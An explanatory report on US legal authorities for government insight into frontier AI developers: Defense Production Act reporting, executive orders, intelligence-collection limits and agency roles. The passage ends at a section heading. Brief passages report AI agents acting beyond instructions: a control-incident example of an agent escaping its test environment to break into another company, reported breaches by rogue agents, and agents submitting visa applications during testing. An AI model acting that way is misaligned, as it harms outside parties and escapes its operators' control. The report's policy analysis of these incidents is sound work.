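# Legal authorities for government visibility into domestic frontier AI developers

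## What governments want to know, and how law can obtain it

A small number of private companies build the most capable general-purpose AI models in the United States. These frontier developers decide what to train, test the results themselves and, except where a few state laws require disclosure, choose what to publish. Government visibility into their work means reliable and timely knowledge of their training runs, what their models can do, how securely they hold those models, and what has gone wrong. The relevant American law is scattered across a Korean War-era statute on defense production, regulators' general powers, contracts, state laws and a series of presidential orders since 2023.

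Government interest has grown with the models' abilities. The Institute for Law & AI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a memorandum written while the 2023 presidential order on AI was in force, describes the usual concerns that a frontier model might help terrorists or hostile states acquire chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, or launch cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. By 2026 the concern about cyberattacks had become concrete. A law firm's summary on Mondaq, a legal news site, traces the June 2026 presidential order on AI security to models that could find and exploit severe software flaws on their own, including Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber.

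The federal traffic safety agency crash-tests cars with dummies, shares the data with the public and uses it to set standards, as the Associated Press recounted in América TeVé's *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca*. The agency can test any car on the market, but an unreleased AI model sits on servers that the developer controls, and outsiders may not know that it exists. To learn about such a model, the government needs the company's agreement, a law that makes agreement unnecessary, or espionage. As of late November 2026, Congress had passed no such law written for frontier AI. Tam's *United States*, a survey of the emerging rules, describes unenacted federal bills for audits, incident reports and tests before release.

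### The facts in question

Developers train a model by having computers repeatedly adjust its internal numbers until its outputs fit the training data. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, and a compute threshold is the amount, often 10^26 operations, above which a legal duty applies. A chip that sustained 10^15 operations a second would need about 3,200 years to reach 10^26, and 30,000 such chips would need about 39 days. A developer can estimate training compute before a run begins, which makes it a convenient trigger for early notice. It is a rougher guide to danger, since a better training method can yield a more capable model from less compute. The June 2026 order, printed in full in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), instead defines a "covered frontier model" as one that reaches the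 cutoff on a classified test of cyber ability. This tracks the danger more closely, but it can't be applied until there is a model to test.

Governments want to know who holds a model's weights, the numbers produced by training, and how the developer protects them. Someone who steals the weights can run the model on other machines without paying to train it and without the developer monitoring its use. The 2023 order required developers to report who held the weights and how they were protected. According to Brookings, California law requires developers to have safety frameworks, which must describe their cybersecurity for unreleased weights.

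Companies test their models before release, often by red-teaming, in which testers try to elicit harmful behavior. The results are the most direct evidence available of how dangerous a model is, and at first only the company has them.

Internal deployment is a developer's use of a model inside the company, before or without public release. For example, an unreleased model might spend months writing code for its successor while customers still use the previous version. A rule that applies only at release would not cover that work. California asks for information earlier, by having large developers send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63*. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*, reported on a framework from the group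 Americans for Responsible Innovation that would go further by having companies disclose how they use AI to develop new models.

An incident report is a notice to government that a model caused or nearly caused harm, escaped its limits or was stolen. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of slides for a May 2026 workshop, distinguishes this formal notification from information sharing, the continuing exchange among developers, researchers, governments and civil society. The report can be short. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), California asks for the nature of the incident, its date, and whether it involved a frontier model.

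Deciding what counts as an incident is harder. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* quotes a definition that federal agencies offered in October 2026. A "control incident" occurs when an AI agent, a model that acts through software tools, takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an attacker directed the action. For example, an agent that left its closed test environment and broke into an outside company's system without being told to would qualify.

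### Four ways of learning them

A government can learn a company's secrets by collecting them covertly, compelling disclosure, making disclosure a condition of some benefit, or relying on the company to volunteer them. These methods differ in who controls what the government learns and in what happens if the company refuses.

| Way | Who decides what the government sees | What happens on refusal |
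| --- | --- | --- |
| Secret collection | The government alone | The company has no occasion to refuse, since it does not know |
| Compelled disclosure | A legislature, or an agency or court acting under a statute | Penalties, or a court order to comply |
| Condition of a benefit | The government proposes terms and the company takes them or walks away | The company loses the contract, grant or license |
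| Voluntary disclosure | The company, within any terms it has negotiated | No legal penalty |

Secret collection includes intercepting messages and recruiting insiders. Intelligence law largely bars its use against companies incorporated in the United States, so nearly all the debate is about other ways to obtain information.

Governments can compel disclosure through a single demand or a standing duty to report. A single demand, such as a subpoena for documents about a known breach, requires the official who issues it to know roughly what to ask for. A standing duty requires a company to report whenever a certain event occurs, so it can alert the government to something no official suspected. A company that ignores either breaks the law, but it keeps considerable control over the content of what it discloses. For example, a developer that must summarize its own risk assessment still carries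 out the assessment and writes the summary.

When the government makes disclosure a condition of a benefit, its leverage depends on how much the company wants that benefit. The Institute for Law & AI says the government could attach such terms to federal funding and to contracts under the Defense Production Act. For instance, a defense agency that buys access to a model could require the vendor to report security breaches within a day, but a developer with plenty of private customers can avoid that requirement by declining the sale.

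Since 2025, the federal government has relied mainly on voluntary disclosure. For example, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed to testing by the Commerce Department's AI center, according to ExecutiveGov's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*. The June 2026 order invites developers to give the government access to covered frontier models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that a major developer may decline to participate.

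A company can refuse a voluntary request without legal penalty, but it can still face pressure to comply. The summary on Mondaq expects participation under the June order to be close to mandatory in practice, because a company that stays out risks national security scrutiny and harm to its reputation. The Congressional Research Service also mentions that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities, which a developer would presumably consider when deciding whether to accept the same administration's invitation. But this kind of pressure doesn't define what a company must provide, and officials can't enforce it in court. It can also disappear if the administration's attitude changes.

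Employees don't fit neatly into the scheme because they may tell the government things the company would rather keep private. Connecticut has legislated whistleblower protections and internal channels for reporting risks, as Tam notes.

### Orders, regulations and statutes

Whether a company has to answer the government's questions depends on the kind of legal instrument the government uses. A statute is a law that Congress passes and the President normally signs; state legislatures and governors make state statutes similarly. A statute can impose duties on private companies and attach penalties. It lasts until it is repealed, unless it contains a sunset clause, which ends its powers on a fixed date if Congress does not renew them.

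A regulation is a rule that an agency writes under authority from a statute, and it binds companies much as the statute does. The agency usually has to publish a draft and consider comments first, and a court can strike the rule down if it goes beyond what the statute allows.

An executive order is the President's instruction to the executive branch. It binds agencies, but it binds companies only where a statute (or, rarely, the Constitution) already gives the President power over them. Executive Order 14434, of September 29, 2026, shows how little an order can do alone. It tells agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", which explains the unusual names of several offices. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) notes that the order changes no statute, imposes no obligation on private parties and has no penalty, and that only Congress can change the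 statutory definition of AI.

Executive Order 14110, issued in 2023, reached companies through an existing statute. Section 705 of the Defense Production Act lets the President obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise" in order to administer the Act. An earlier order had delegated that power to the Commerce Department, and Executive Order 14110 instructed Commerce to use it on developers of "dual-use foundation models", its term for powerful general-purpose models that could seriously threaten security or public safety. When President Trump rescinded the order on January 20, 2025, he withdrew the instruction but left the statute unchanged. The statutory power lapses unless Congress keeps renewing it, and the 2019 renewal ran only to September 2025.

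New legislation is slower to make and harder to undo. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes a House bill, the American AI Security Act, that would direct Commerce to write regulations requiring developers to give the National Security Agency their models before release, along with information on training, safety tests and deployment plans. Congress would have to pass the bill and Commerce write the rules before developers had any obligation. After that, a new President could not cancel the statutory duty without Congress.

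State statutes bind companies too, and a federal statute can displace them, which lawyers call preemption. An executive order cannot repeal a state law.

### The agencies

- The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), in the Commerce Department, runs export controls and industrial base surveys, which are mandatory questionnaires to companies in a defense-relevant industry. When the Institute for Law & AI wrote, its last survey of the AI sector dated from 1994.
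- The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), also in Commerce, develops measurement methods and technical standards.
- The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), inside NIST, makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified tests of their models. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* sets out its mission under its new official name. The Associated Press puts its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.
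- The National Security Agency (NSA), the military's signals intelligence and code-breaking agency, handles classified testing, and its director decides which models count as covered frontier models.
- The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), in the Department of Homeland Security, defends civilian federal networks and receives reports of cyber incidents.
- The Treasury Department leads the clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities that the June 2026 order created.
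- The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces consumer protection and antitrust law across most of the economy, AI companies included.
- The Super Intelligence Force, an interagency task force under the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, has 120 days to report on AI's risks. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* notes that its reported charter raises the question of a legal duty on AI laboratories to notify the government of security breaches.
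- California's Office of Emergency Services receives the incident reports and internal-use risk summaries that state law requires.

### Timeline, October 2023 to December 2026

- October 30, 2023: President Biden signs Executive Order 14110.
- January 2024: Commerce begins to require reports from developers, by the 29th at the latest, according to the Institute for Law & AI.
- January 20, 2025: President Trump rescinds Executive Order 14110.
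- September 29, 2025: California enacts SB 53, its frontier AI law, by the date in AGORA's *California SB 53*.
- December 11, 2025: Trump signs the order in the Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which seeks a single national AI policy.
- January 2026: California's law takes effect.
- May 2026: CAISI signs its agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.
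- June 2, 2026: Trump signs Executive Order 14409, on voluntary access to covered frontier models.
- June 5, 2026: Trump issues a national security memorandum, NSPM-11, on government use of frontier models and the security of AI data centers.
- June 25, 2026: House members introduce a bill to make developers report dangerous capabilities, the subject of PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026).
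- August 4, 2026: Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, reports that the June order's testing framework is final, weeks after rogue AI agents breached companies.
- September 2026: The framework's text is still secret, as CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports.
- September 29, 2026: Six technology companies sign a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside audits, which Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) summarizes.
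- October 4, 2026: Trump names Clayton to lead the Super Intelligence Force, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).
- October 16, 2026: NIST, NSA and CISA publish ten voluntary practices for control incidents.
- November 3, 2026: Democrats win both houses of Congress; Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, record promises of investigations and subpoenas.
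- November 10, 2026: Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduce the American AI Security Act.
- December 3, 2026: The accord's signatories agree to hire external auditors by December 31 and to have minimum standards for internal controls by January 31, 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

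## Limits on intelligence collection against American companies

American law mostly prevents intelligence agencies from spying on American frontier developers, though no single clause prohibits spying on companies. The limits come from overlapping rules about what counts as foreign intelligence, who may collect it inside the country, and which targets and techniques need a judge's approval. Without these limits, the National Security Agency could learn a great deal about a developer by reading its engineers' email, and the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) could learn more by recruiting one of them, as both agencies ordinarily do abroad.

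### The CIA's lack of domestic powers

When Congress created the CIA in 1947, it denied the agency police, subpoena and law enforcement powers, along with "internal security functions". Justia's *2020 US Code* (2020) puts the same limits on the agency's Director. In 1975 a commission under Vice President Nelson Rockefeller examined the CIA's activities inside the United States. Its *Legal Analysis* concluded that everything the agency does must relate in some way to foreign intelligence.

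The CIA can't demand a developer's test results, and it has no general responsibility for protecting the country from dangers that arise at home. It can still collect intelligence overseas on foreign threats, such as a plan by another country's spies to steal an American model.

### Executive Order 12333

Executive Order 12333, which President Reagan issued in 1981 and later presidents amended, contains most of the working rules for American intelligence agencies. It defines foreign intelligence as information about the capabilities, intentions or activities of foreign governments, organizations or persons, or of international terrorists. Information about an American company's training run in Texas falls outside this definition, however dangerous the resulting model is.

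The order gives special protection to US persons: citizens, permanent residents, associations made up mostly of either, and corporations incorporated in the United States, except those that a foreign government directs and controls. A company's status therefore depends more on where it is incorporated than on who owns it. The American subsidiary of a private Chinese firm would normally qualify, while a subsidiary that an American developer incorporates in London would not, although the Americans who work there would still be US persons.

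Agencies may collect, keep or share information about US persons only under procedures that the Attorney General has approved, and the order lists ten kinds of information that the procedures must allow. Several matter for AI companies:

- public information, and information that the person concerned agrees to give
- foreign intelligence and counterintelligence, including about corporations
- information needed to protect the safety of people or organizations
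- information that an agency obtains incidentally and that may point to a crime

The safety category probably doesn't allow intelligence collection against American AI developers, even though a model that can help build a weapon plainly threatens people's safety. The categories describe what an agency may hold while it carries out its assigned missions, which for the NSA and CIA are foreign intelligence and counterintelligence. The order also more specifically bars agencies other than the FBI from collecting foreign intelligence inside the country for the purpose of learning about the domestic activities of US persons.

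Other rules restrict how agencies collect intelligence. Agencies must use the least intrusive means feasible inside the United States or against US persons abroad, so an analyst who can find an answer in a company's published safety report should not seek a wiretap. The CIA may not conduct electronic surveillance in the country except for training, testing and countermeasures against hostile surveillance. Outside narrow exceptions, only the FBI may search property without consent or physically follow an American in the United States. To secretly place an officer on a developer's staff, an agency would need procedures approved by the Attorney General and a finding that the placement was essential to a lawful purpose.

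These limits rest on Executive Order 12333, which a later president can rewrite and which states that it creates no rights enforceable in court. According to a 2013 NSA factsheet published by The Intercept (2014), the agency ran most of its signals intelligence solely under this order. A president could remove American companies from the order's definition of a US person without a vote in Congress. The companies would lose one layer of protection, though the Constitution and the surveillance statutes would still apply.

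### FISA and Section 702

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA) put judges in charge of national security wiretaps inside the United States. Under the text on GovInfo, a judge must find probable cause to believe that the target is a foreign power or its agent, and that such a power or agent is using, or is about to use, the phone line, account or place under surveillance. For an American, being an agent generally means knowingly working for a foreign power in activities such as spying, sabotage or terrorism. No US person qualifies solely because of activities that the First Amendment protects, so a company that openly publishes its research would presumably not become China's agent just because Chinese engineers read it.

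The requirement that a foreign power be involved still applies in an emergency. The Attorney General can authorize surveillance for up to seven days before a judge rules, but only after reasonably determining that the facts would support an ordinary order. An alarming AI model would not justify even this temporary surveillance if no foreign power were involved.

Under Section 702, which Congress added to FISA in 2008, the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence jointly approve a program of collection for up to a year, and a special court reviews the program's rules instead of each target. The government can then direct communications companies to hand over a foreign target's messages. The U.S. Government Publishing Office's *Procedures for targeting certain persons outside the United States* (2023) gives the statute as it stood before amendments in 2024. That version forbade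 intentionally targeting anyone known to be in the United States, or US persons anywhere. It also forbade reverse targeting, in which an agency targets a foreigner abroad in order to collect information on a particular person in the United States. Because FISA counts a corporation as a person, an analyst couldn't target a foreign contractor in Singapore to collect information on the San Francisco developer that hired him.

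The collection still picks up Americans' messages. KIOS's *With no deal on reforms, Congress passes stopgap plan* (2026), an NPR story, reports nearly 350,000 targets a year, and some of them are in touch with Americans. If an engineer at a Chinese laboratory is a target and writes to a friend at an American laboratory, the NSA may get both sides of the conversation. Minimization rules limit how long agencies may keep information about the American and when they may share it or reveal that person's name.

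Separate rules govern whether an analyst may search that collection for an American company's name. The 2023 text required agencies to keep a record of search terms that identify US persons. It required the FBI to get a court order before reading the results only in certain criminal investigations unrelated to national security. A search for signs that a foreign intelligence service was trying to obtain a developer's weights would have had a foreign intelligence purpose, but a search to find out what the developer planned to train next would not.

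Section 702 has also lapsed. According to Homeland Security News Wire's *FISA Section 702 Lapsed on Friday* (2026), all of FISA's Title VII expired on June 12, 2026, while the ordinary wiretap and search provisions continued. Title VII had required agencies to get a judge's order to target an American abroad where a warrant would be needed at home (this rule is also on GovInfo). Without that rule, the main protection for an American developer's staff overseas appears to be Executive Order 12333, which requires the Attorney General to find probable cause that the surveillance is directed against a foreign power or its agent.

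Collection under Section 702 continues despite the lapse. As of November 20, 2026, existing court orders allowed it until March 17, 2027, according to Sledge's *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (2026). Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?* reports that Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, testified that month that the lapse had not substantially reduced the number of communications collected. He wanted a quick renewal so that communications companies wouldn't start refusing to comply. Baratta's *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (2026) describes a plan to attach the renewal to the annual defense bill before the new Congress arrives. The main dispute is over whether to require a warrant for searches about Americans, and neither outcome would change the ban on targeting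 American companies.

### The FBI's guidelines

The FBI has the most room to act at home because it is both an intelligence agency and a police force. The *Attorney General's Guidelines for Domestic FBI Operations*, issued by Michael Mukasey in 2008, tie the methods agents may use to the strength of their evidence. In an "assessment", agents need a proper purpose but no evidence of wrongdoing. They can read public sources, consult government records, talk to informants and ask people questions. A preliminary investigation requires information or an allegation that a crime or a national security threat may exist. A full investigation requires specific facts indicating such a crime or threat, and it allows agents to use every lawful method, including court-approved wiretaps.

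An FBI assessment must concern a federal crime, a threat to national security or foreign intelligence. The guidelines define national security threats largely in terms of foreign actors: international terrorism, foreign espionage and sabotage, and foreign computer intrusions. They give the Attorney General some room to add other matters consistent with Executive Order 12333. An Attorney General might use that room to have the FBI look at dangerous models in general, but this would not give the FBI any new power to compel answers.

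### An American model with no foreign link

Suppose officials hear from an acquaintance in the industry that a company in San Francisco has trained a model able to shut down parts of the power grid. The company is American, the model is unreleased, and nobody has stolen it, misused it or offered it to a foreign buyer.

The NSA may not intercept the company's messages, because it has no foreign power to name in a FISA application and no foreign target whose messages it actually wants. It may read whatever the company has published and ask the company for a briefing or a test. It may also lend its experts to another department dealing with the company, because Executive Order 12333 allows intelligence agencies to provide technical knowledge and staff if their general counsel approves.

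The CIA can do less. It may read public material and pass what it finds to the FBI. Even a briefing volunteered by the company would be hard to justify, because the Rockefeller Commission's reading of the CIA's authority requires some connection to foreign intelligence, which is absent here.

The FBI may read public sources and, if it can state a proper purpose, send agents to ask questions, which the company may decline to answer. No federal statute makes it a crime merely to train a dangerous model, so agents would have trouble justifying a full investigation or getting a search warrant. The FBI can also accept information that a worried employee volunteers. The NSA would have a harder time relying on such an employee. Under older NSA procedures, archived by the research project GUARDINT, only an official or governing body with actual or apparent authority can consent for an organization,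 and an ordinary engineer would usually lack that authority.

Small changes to the facts open up quite different powers:

| Fact added to the case | What becomes lawful |
| --- | --- |
| A foreign spy service recruits one of the engineers | The FBI can open a counterintelligence investigation and seek a FISA order against the engineer |
| A foreign laboratory obtains the weights | The NSA can target that laboratory's foreign staff abroad, and must minimize what it learns about the American company |
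| The model breaks into another company's network | The FBI can investigate a possible computer crime, with subpoenas and search warrants |
| The company invites the NSA to test the model | The NSA can receive what the company chooses to provide |
| A foreign government turns out to direct and control the company | The company loses its status as a US person under Executive Order 12333 |

The government could learn a lot about a laboratory's security from a counterintelligence case, but only after a foreign service had shown an interest, and the case would center on the spy. Computer crime law is also an imperfect fit for a model that acts on its own. The June 2026 order directs prosecutors to prioritize people who use AI to break into computers, according to Mondaq, but the main hacking statute generally requires an intentional or knowing act. A developer whose model broke into a computer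 without being told to could argue that nobody at the company intended the break-in.

### Whether the limits should stand

Much of the case for keeping these limits comes from the Church Committee, a Senate committee led by Frank Church that investigated the intelligence agencies in 1975 and 1976. It found that the FBI had tried to disrupt civil rights and antiwar groups, and that the CIA had opened Americans' mail and kept files on protesters. The NSA had obtained copies of international telegrams from three American companies for decades, under a program called SHAMROCK. Officials had justified much of this by pointing to possible foreign influence. Congress's main response on wiretapping was to pass FISA.

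SHAMROCK is the closest precedent for AI developers. The telegraph companies cooperated, and the people whose messages they handed over knew nothing about it. A frontier developer holds the private conversations of a very large number of users, so secret access to its systems could easily become secret access to theirs. Secrecy also prevents a company from contesting the surveillance, and the public can't undo it after learning of it years later. Supporters of the limits can also cite recent events. WSOC-TV's *A key US government surveillance program is set to expire* recounts improper FBI searches of Section 702 data for information about political figures and people connected with the January 6 riot and the 2020 racial justice protests. It also describes the alarm in 2026 when President Trump picked Bill Pulte as acting intelligence director. Pulte was a housing official who had helped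 bring doubtful mortgage fraud investigations against Trump's perceived enemies.

The opposing argument is that the rules produce an absurd result. The NSA can read an engineer's messages in Hangzhou without a warrant, and the CIA can recruit his colleague, but both agencies must rely on press releases and invitations to learn about a more capable model in California. A model that can cripple a power grid is just as dangerous if its developer is American. The drafters of the 1970s and 1980s assumed that the gravest technical threats would come from foreign states or the American government's own programs, and private frontier AI is neither. On this view, analysts end up better informed about Chinese laboratories than American ones, and the developments that most surprise the President are domestic.

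The statutes and the order confirm the legal half of that argument, but the claim about what analysts know is only an assertion. Permission to spy on a Chinese laboratory doesn't mean the spying succeeds, and the government can learn a good deal about American developers without spying, including from public safety reports and CAISI's test access. A fair comparison would need classified assessments of developers in both countries.

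The public record supports the narrower claim that officials think they learn too little from American companies. MeriTalk (2026) describes a case in which Anthropic's AI agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website during testing between May and August 2026. Clayton cited the case to explain why his task force was considering mandatory incident reports. The case involves no comparison with China, and it doesn't show that secret collection would have helped. The applications arrived on a government website, and better logging there or a phone call from the company could have revealed the problem.

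If the government has a blind spot, Congress could require developers to report their most dangerous results, which would give analysts the facts without intercepting anyone's communications. Loosening intelligence law would be justified only by something that open reporting would miss, most likely because a company lied. But investigators with subpoenas or inspection rights can catch many lies too. Secret collection is therefore a poor first remedy, even for people who find the present asymmetry absurd.

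### What changes when companies share openly

Executive Order 12333 lets intelligence agencies hold information that the person concerned has agreed to give. A developer that invites the NSA to test a model therefore removes the main legal obstacle, and the agency needs neither a foreign target nor a judge's approval. The company controls what it hands over, and the Attorney General's procedures govern how the agency keeps and shares that information.

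The NSA's role in deciding which models the June 2026 order covers rests on this kind of consent. The agency brings expertise to the role because it knows what skilled attackers can do and what would surprise them. But its two missions conflict, since it both collects foreign intelligence and protects American systems, and a newly discovered software flaw is useful for either. A developer that shares a model able to find such flaws has to trust that the agency will report them for repair. According to Mondaq, the order promises protections for confidentiality, intellectual property and security but leaves the details to implementation.

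The Director of National Intelligence's power lies mostly in gathering what other departments already know. His office has no authority of its own to collect secretly, since the Department of Defense text of Executive Order 12333 limits it to open collection and public sources. President Trump's post creating the Super Intelligence Force, printed in AFP's *US Intelligence Chief Jay Clayton To Head Trump's New 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026), gives the group a coordinating role and names the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission among its leaders. Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI* reports, citing the Wall Street Journal, that the group's charter calls for recommendations on strengthening the federal response "under existing authorities". Clayton's appointment in October therefore gave him no subpoena power and no new right to enter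 a laboratory.

However, the same executive order requires the heads of all departments to give the Director access to information relevant to national security, unless the law, the President or the Attorney General excludes it. A developer's report to the Commerce Department about a dangerous model could easily meet that description. The order also defines national intelligence much more broadly than foreign intelligence, covering information from any source that concerns more than one agency and involves threats to the country. The Director may therefore learn a fact about an American company from a civilian department that obtained it lawfully, even if the NSA could not lawfully have collected it.

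### Civilian or intelligence recipients

People who want to keep the longstanding limits on intelligence collection have good reason to prefer that developers' information go to civilian agencies, such as CAISI for model tests and CISA for security incidents. These agencies can publish findings, and outside researchers can check their methods. They don't run spying operations, so a company's foreign customers have less reason to fear that a safety test also gives American intelligence access. Project SHAMROCK is also relevant, because the telegraph companies' willingness to cooperate did not protect their customers.

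The case for giving this information to intelligence agencies is mostly practical. The NSA has secure facilities, cleared staff and experience with the attacks that the tests are meant to measure. It can also compare a developer's security report with what foreign spies are saying, which may be the only way to discover that someone has already stolen the weights. The bill from Representatives Gottheimer and Lawler would send models to the NSA before release for reasons like these. Clayton, quoted in MeriTalk, wants the government to receive timely incident reports and have "candid and comprehensive" discussions with the companies.

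The case for having a civilian agency handle most information is stronger, because existing rules already let civilian agencies borrow NSA expertise. Commerce could receive a developer's report and ask for NSA specialists to help interpret it, working on Commerce's premises and under Commerce's rules. Tests that use classified attack methods are harder to move to a civilian agency, so the NSA probably has to run those itself. CAISI's small budget is a reason not to give it more work, but Congress can increase a budget more easily than it can rebuild trust after a scandal.

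Naming a civilian agency in a statute would not be enough to keep a developer's reports within that agency, because the Director of National Intelligence can claim access to other departments' files. Congress would also have to specify which intelligence agencies may see the reports, for what purposes, how long they may keep them, and whether they may search them for the names of the developer's employees and users.

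## The case for executive power: the 2023 order

Whether reports go to civilian or intelligence agencies matters only if developers have to send them. The Biden administration believed that a 1950 statute already let it require reports, and it acted on that belief for about a year. Supporters of this approach see no need to wait for Congress. The Commerce Department sent developers its first mandatory questions 88 days after President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, while Congress had still passed no frontier AI law three years after the signing.

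### What section 705 allows

Section 705 of the Defense Production Act, on which the 2023 order (Executive Order 14110) relied, applies to "any person". *Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel*, its text in the U.S. Code, lets the President require reports, make companies keep records, inspect their premises and property, and take sworn testimony wherever he thinks it "necessary or appropriate" to administer or enforce the Act. Commerce could, for instance, require a developer to describe how it protects its weights, send inspectors to check the data center, and question the head of security under oath. The order asked only for "information, reports, or records", the mildest use of the power.

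The information has to serve the Act's purpose. Congress wrote the Act to manage military production and has since widened its definition of "national defense" to include homeland security, energy production and the protection of critical infrastructure. In 2003 Congress added that the President may use section 705 to study whether American industry can support the national defense. *Commerce Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date* (Bullock, 2024) argues that this wording covers frontier AI and that nothing in the Act requires a survey to end. It quotes Jamie Baker, a former federal judge, who found section 705 "clearly written" and the authority it gives "strong". Critics such as the Mercatus Center, a free-market research group, reply that the Act is for tangible supply and production crises.

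The President must also issue regulations that limit when the power can be used. A competent authority must first define the scope and purpose of the inquiry, and officials must make sure that no federal or other responsible agency already has adequate data. The second condition may be harder to meet now than in 2023, because CAISI tests some models by agreement with their developers. Commerce might have to explain what those tests don't cover.

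If a company ignores a subpoena, the government can ask a federal district court to order compliance, and the court can punish further refusal as contempt. A willful violation of section 705 is also a crime. As of April 2026, the penalty was a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. That fine is trivial for a company that can afford to train a frontier model, so the main deterrent is probably the threat of contempt, or of prison for an executive who deliberately hides something.

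Section 705 also protects the information companies hand over. If a company requests confidential treatment, or the President considers the information confidential, officials may not disclose it unless the President determines that withholding it would harm the national defense. An official who willfully breaks this rule faces the same penalties as a company that willfully refuses to answer. These protections make it safer for developers to describe their weaknesses honestly, but the public may never learn what they told the government.

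It is less clear whether Commerce may pass the information to another agency. From 1953 to 1992, section 705 had a paragraph on old price-control records that expressly barred disclosure to most other federal agencies. Congress deleted that paragraph, and the remaining rule, which forbids officials to publish or disclose confidential information, does not mention other agencies. BIS also carries out surveys at the request of the Defense Department, NASA and others, which suggests that it can share at least some information with them. A developer therefore cannot safely assume that section 705 keeps its answers from the intelligence agencies.

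Commerce holds the power under President Obama's 2012 Executive Order 13603 and has delegated it to BIS, which uses it mostly for industrial base surveys. The bureau asks the companies in one industry about their employees, suppliers, finances, production and research, then writes an assessment. An assessment finished in February 2022 covered the supply chains of the information and communications technology industry. Like the 1994 survey of AI, it described an industry at a single point in time. Executive Order 14110 instead called for reports "on an ongoing basis", which the Institute for Law & AI calls unusual.

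### What section 4.2 required

Section 4.2 of the order gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports, first from companies that were developing potential dual-use foundation models or had shown an intent to (Federal Register, 2023). The order defined such a model as one that was trained on broad data, had at least tens of billions of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and was useful in many contexts. The model also had to perform well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or be easy to modify so that it would. A model that met these criteria was covered even if its developer added safeguards against misuse.

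These companies had to tell the government about:

- their current and planned training, including how they protected it from sophisticated attackers
- who owned and who possessed the weights, and the physical and digital security around them
- the results of red-team tests, and what the company had done in response

NIST had not yet written its guidance on red-teaming, so in the meantime the order called for the results of tests on whether a model could find and exploit software flaws, use software or tools to influence real or virtual events, replicate itself, or help non-state groups acquire or use biological weapons. However, a company had to report only the tests it had conducted, so a developer that never checked whether its model could help someone make a pathogen had no result to report.

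The order also required anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a potential large-scale computing cluster to report its existence, location and computing power. These reports would alert the government to the capacity for a large training run even if the owner had not announced a model.

The Secretary of Commerce was to define which models and clusters were reportable, after consulting the Secretaries of State, Defense and Energy and the Director of National Intelligence. Until then, interim thresholds applied. A model was reportable if its training used more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences such as DNA. A cluster was reportable if its machines were in a single data center, had network links of over 100 gigabits a second, and could in theory perform 10^20 operations a second.

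### The January 2024 survey

On January 26, 2024, two days before the deadline, BIS sent its mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing, or planning to develop, potential dual-use foundation models. Gina Raimondo, then the Secretary of Commerce, said that companies would have to tell the department every time they trained a new large language model and share the safety data, according to a news story carried by the Stanford Emerging Technology Review. Raimondo was describing a standing duty, but Bullock calls the survey a one-off. A company that answered it in February 2024 and planned a new model in June would not have had to report again without a further demand or a rule.

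Ben Buchanan, the White House adviser on AI, said the government wanted "to know AI systems are safe before they're released to the public" (Boak, 2024, *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act*). Companies did not yet have to follow a common testing standard, so two developers could have reported results on the same danger that could not be compared. Section 4.2 also gave Commerce no power to block a release. If a company had reported an alarming result, officials would have had to persuade it to delay the release or find another law that let them block it.

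Little else about the survey is public. The White House announced in January 2024 that Commerce had begun to require reports. The law firm Mayer Brown (2024) didn't infer that the announcement referred to a survey until September, when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) mentioned one in its proposed rule. Neither the rule nor its press release, BIS's *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024), names a recipient or gives a result. The story carried by Stanford plausibly predicted that OpenAI, Google and Amazon would be covered, but it doesn't confirm that they received the survey.

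In September 2024, BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the reporting thresholds, a strangely wide range for an agency that had already collected survey answers. Perhaps the answers left BIS unsure, or perhaps it kept the estimate vague to protect them. BIS also wrote that the lowest threshold was above all or virtually all models then in use, citing a public tracker of large models. The survey shows that the executive branch can send out mandatory questions quickly, but outsiders can't tell whether officials learned anything from the answers that they couldn't have found online.

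### The proposed rule of September 2024

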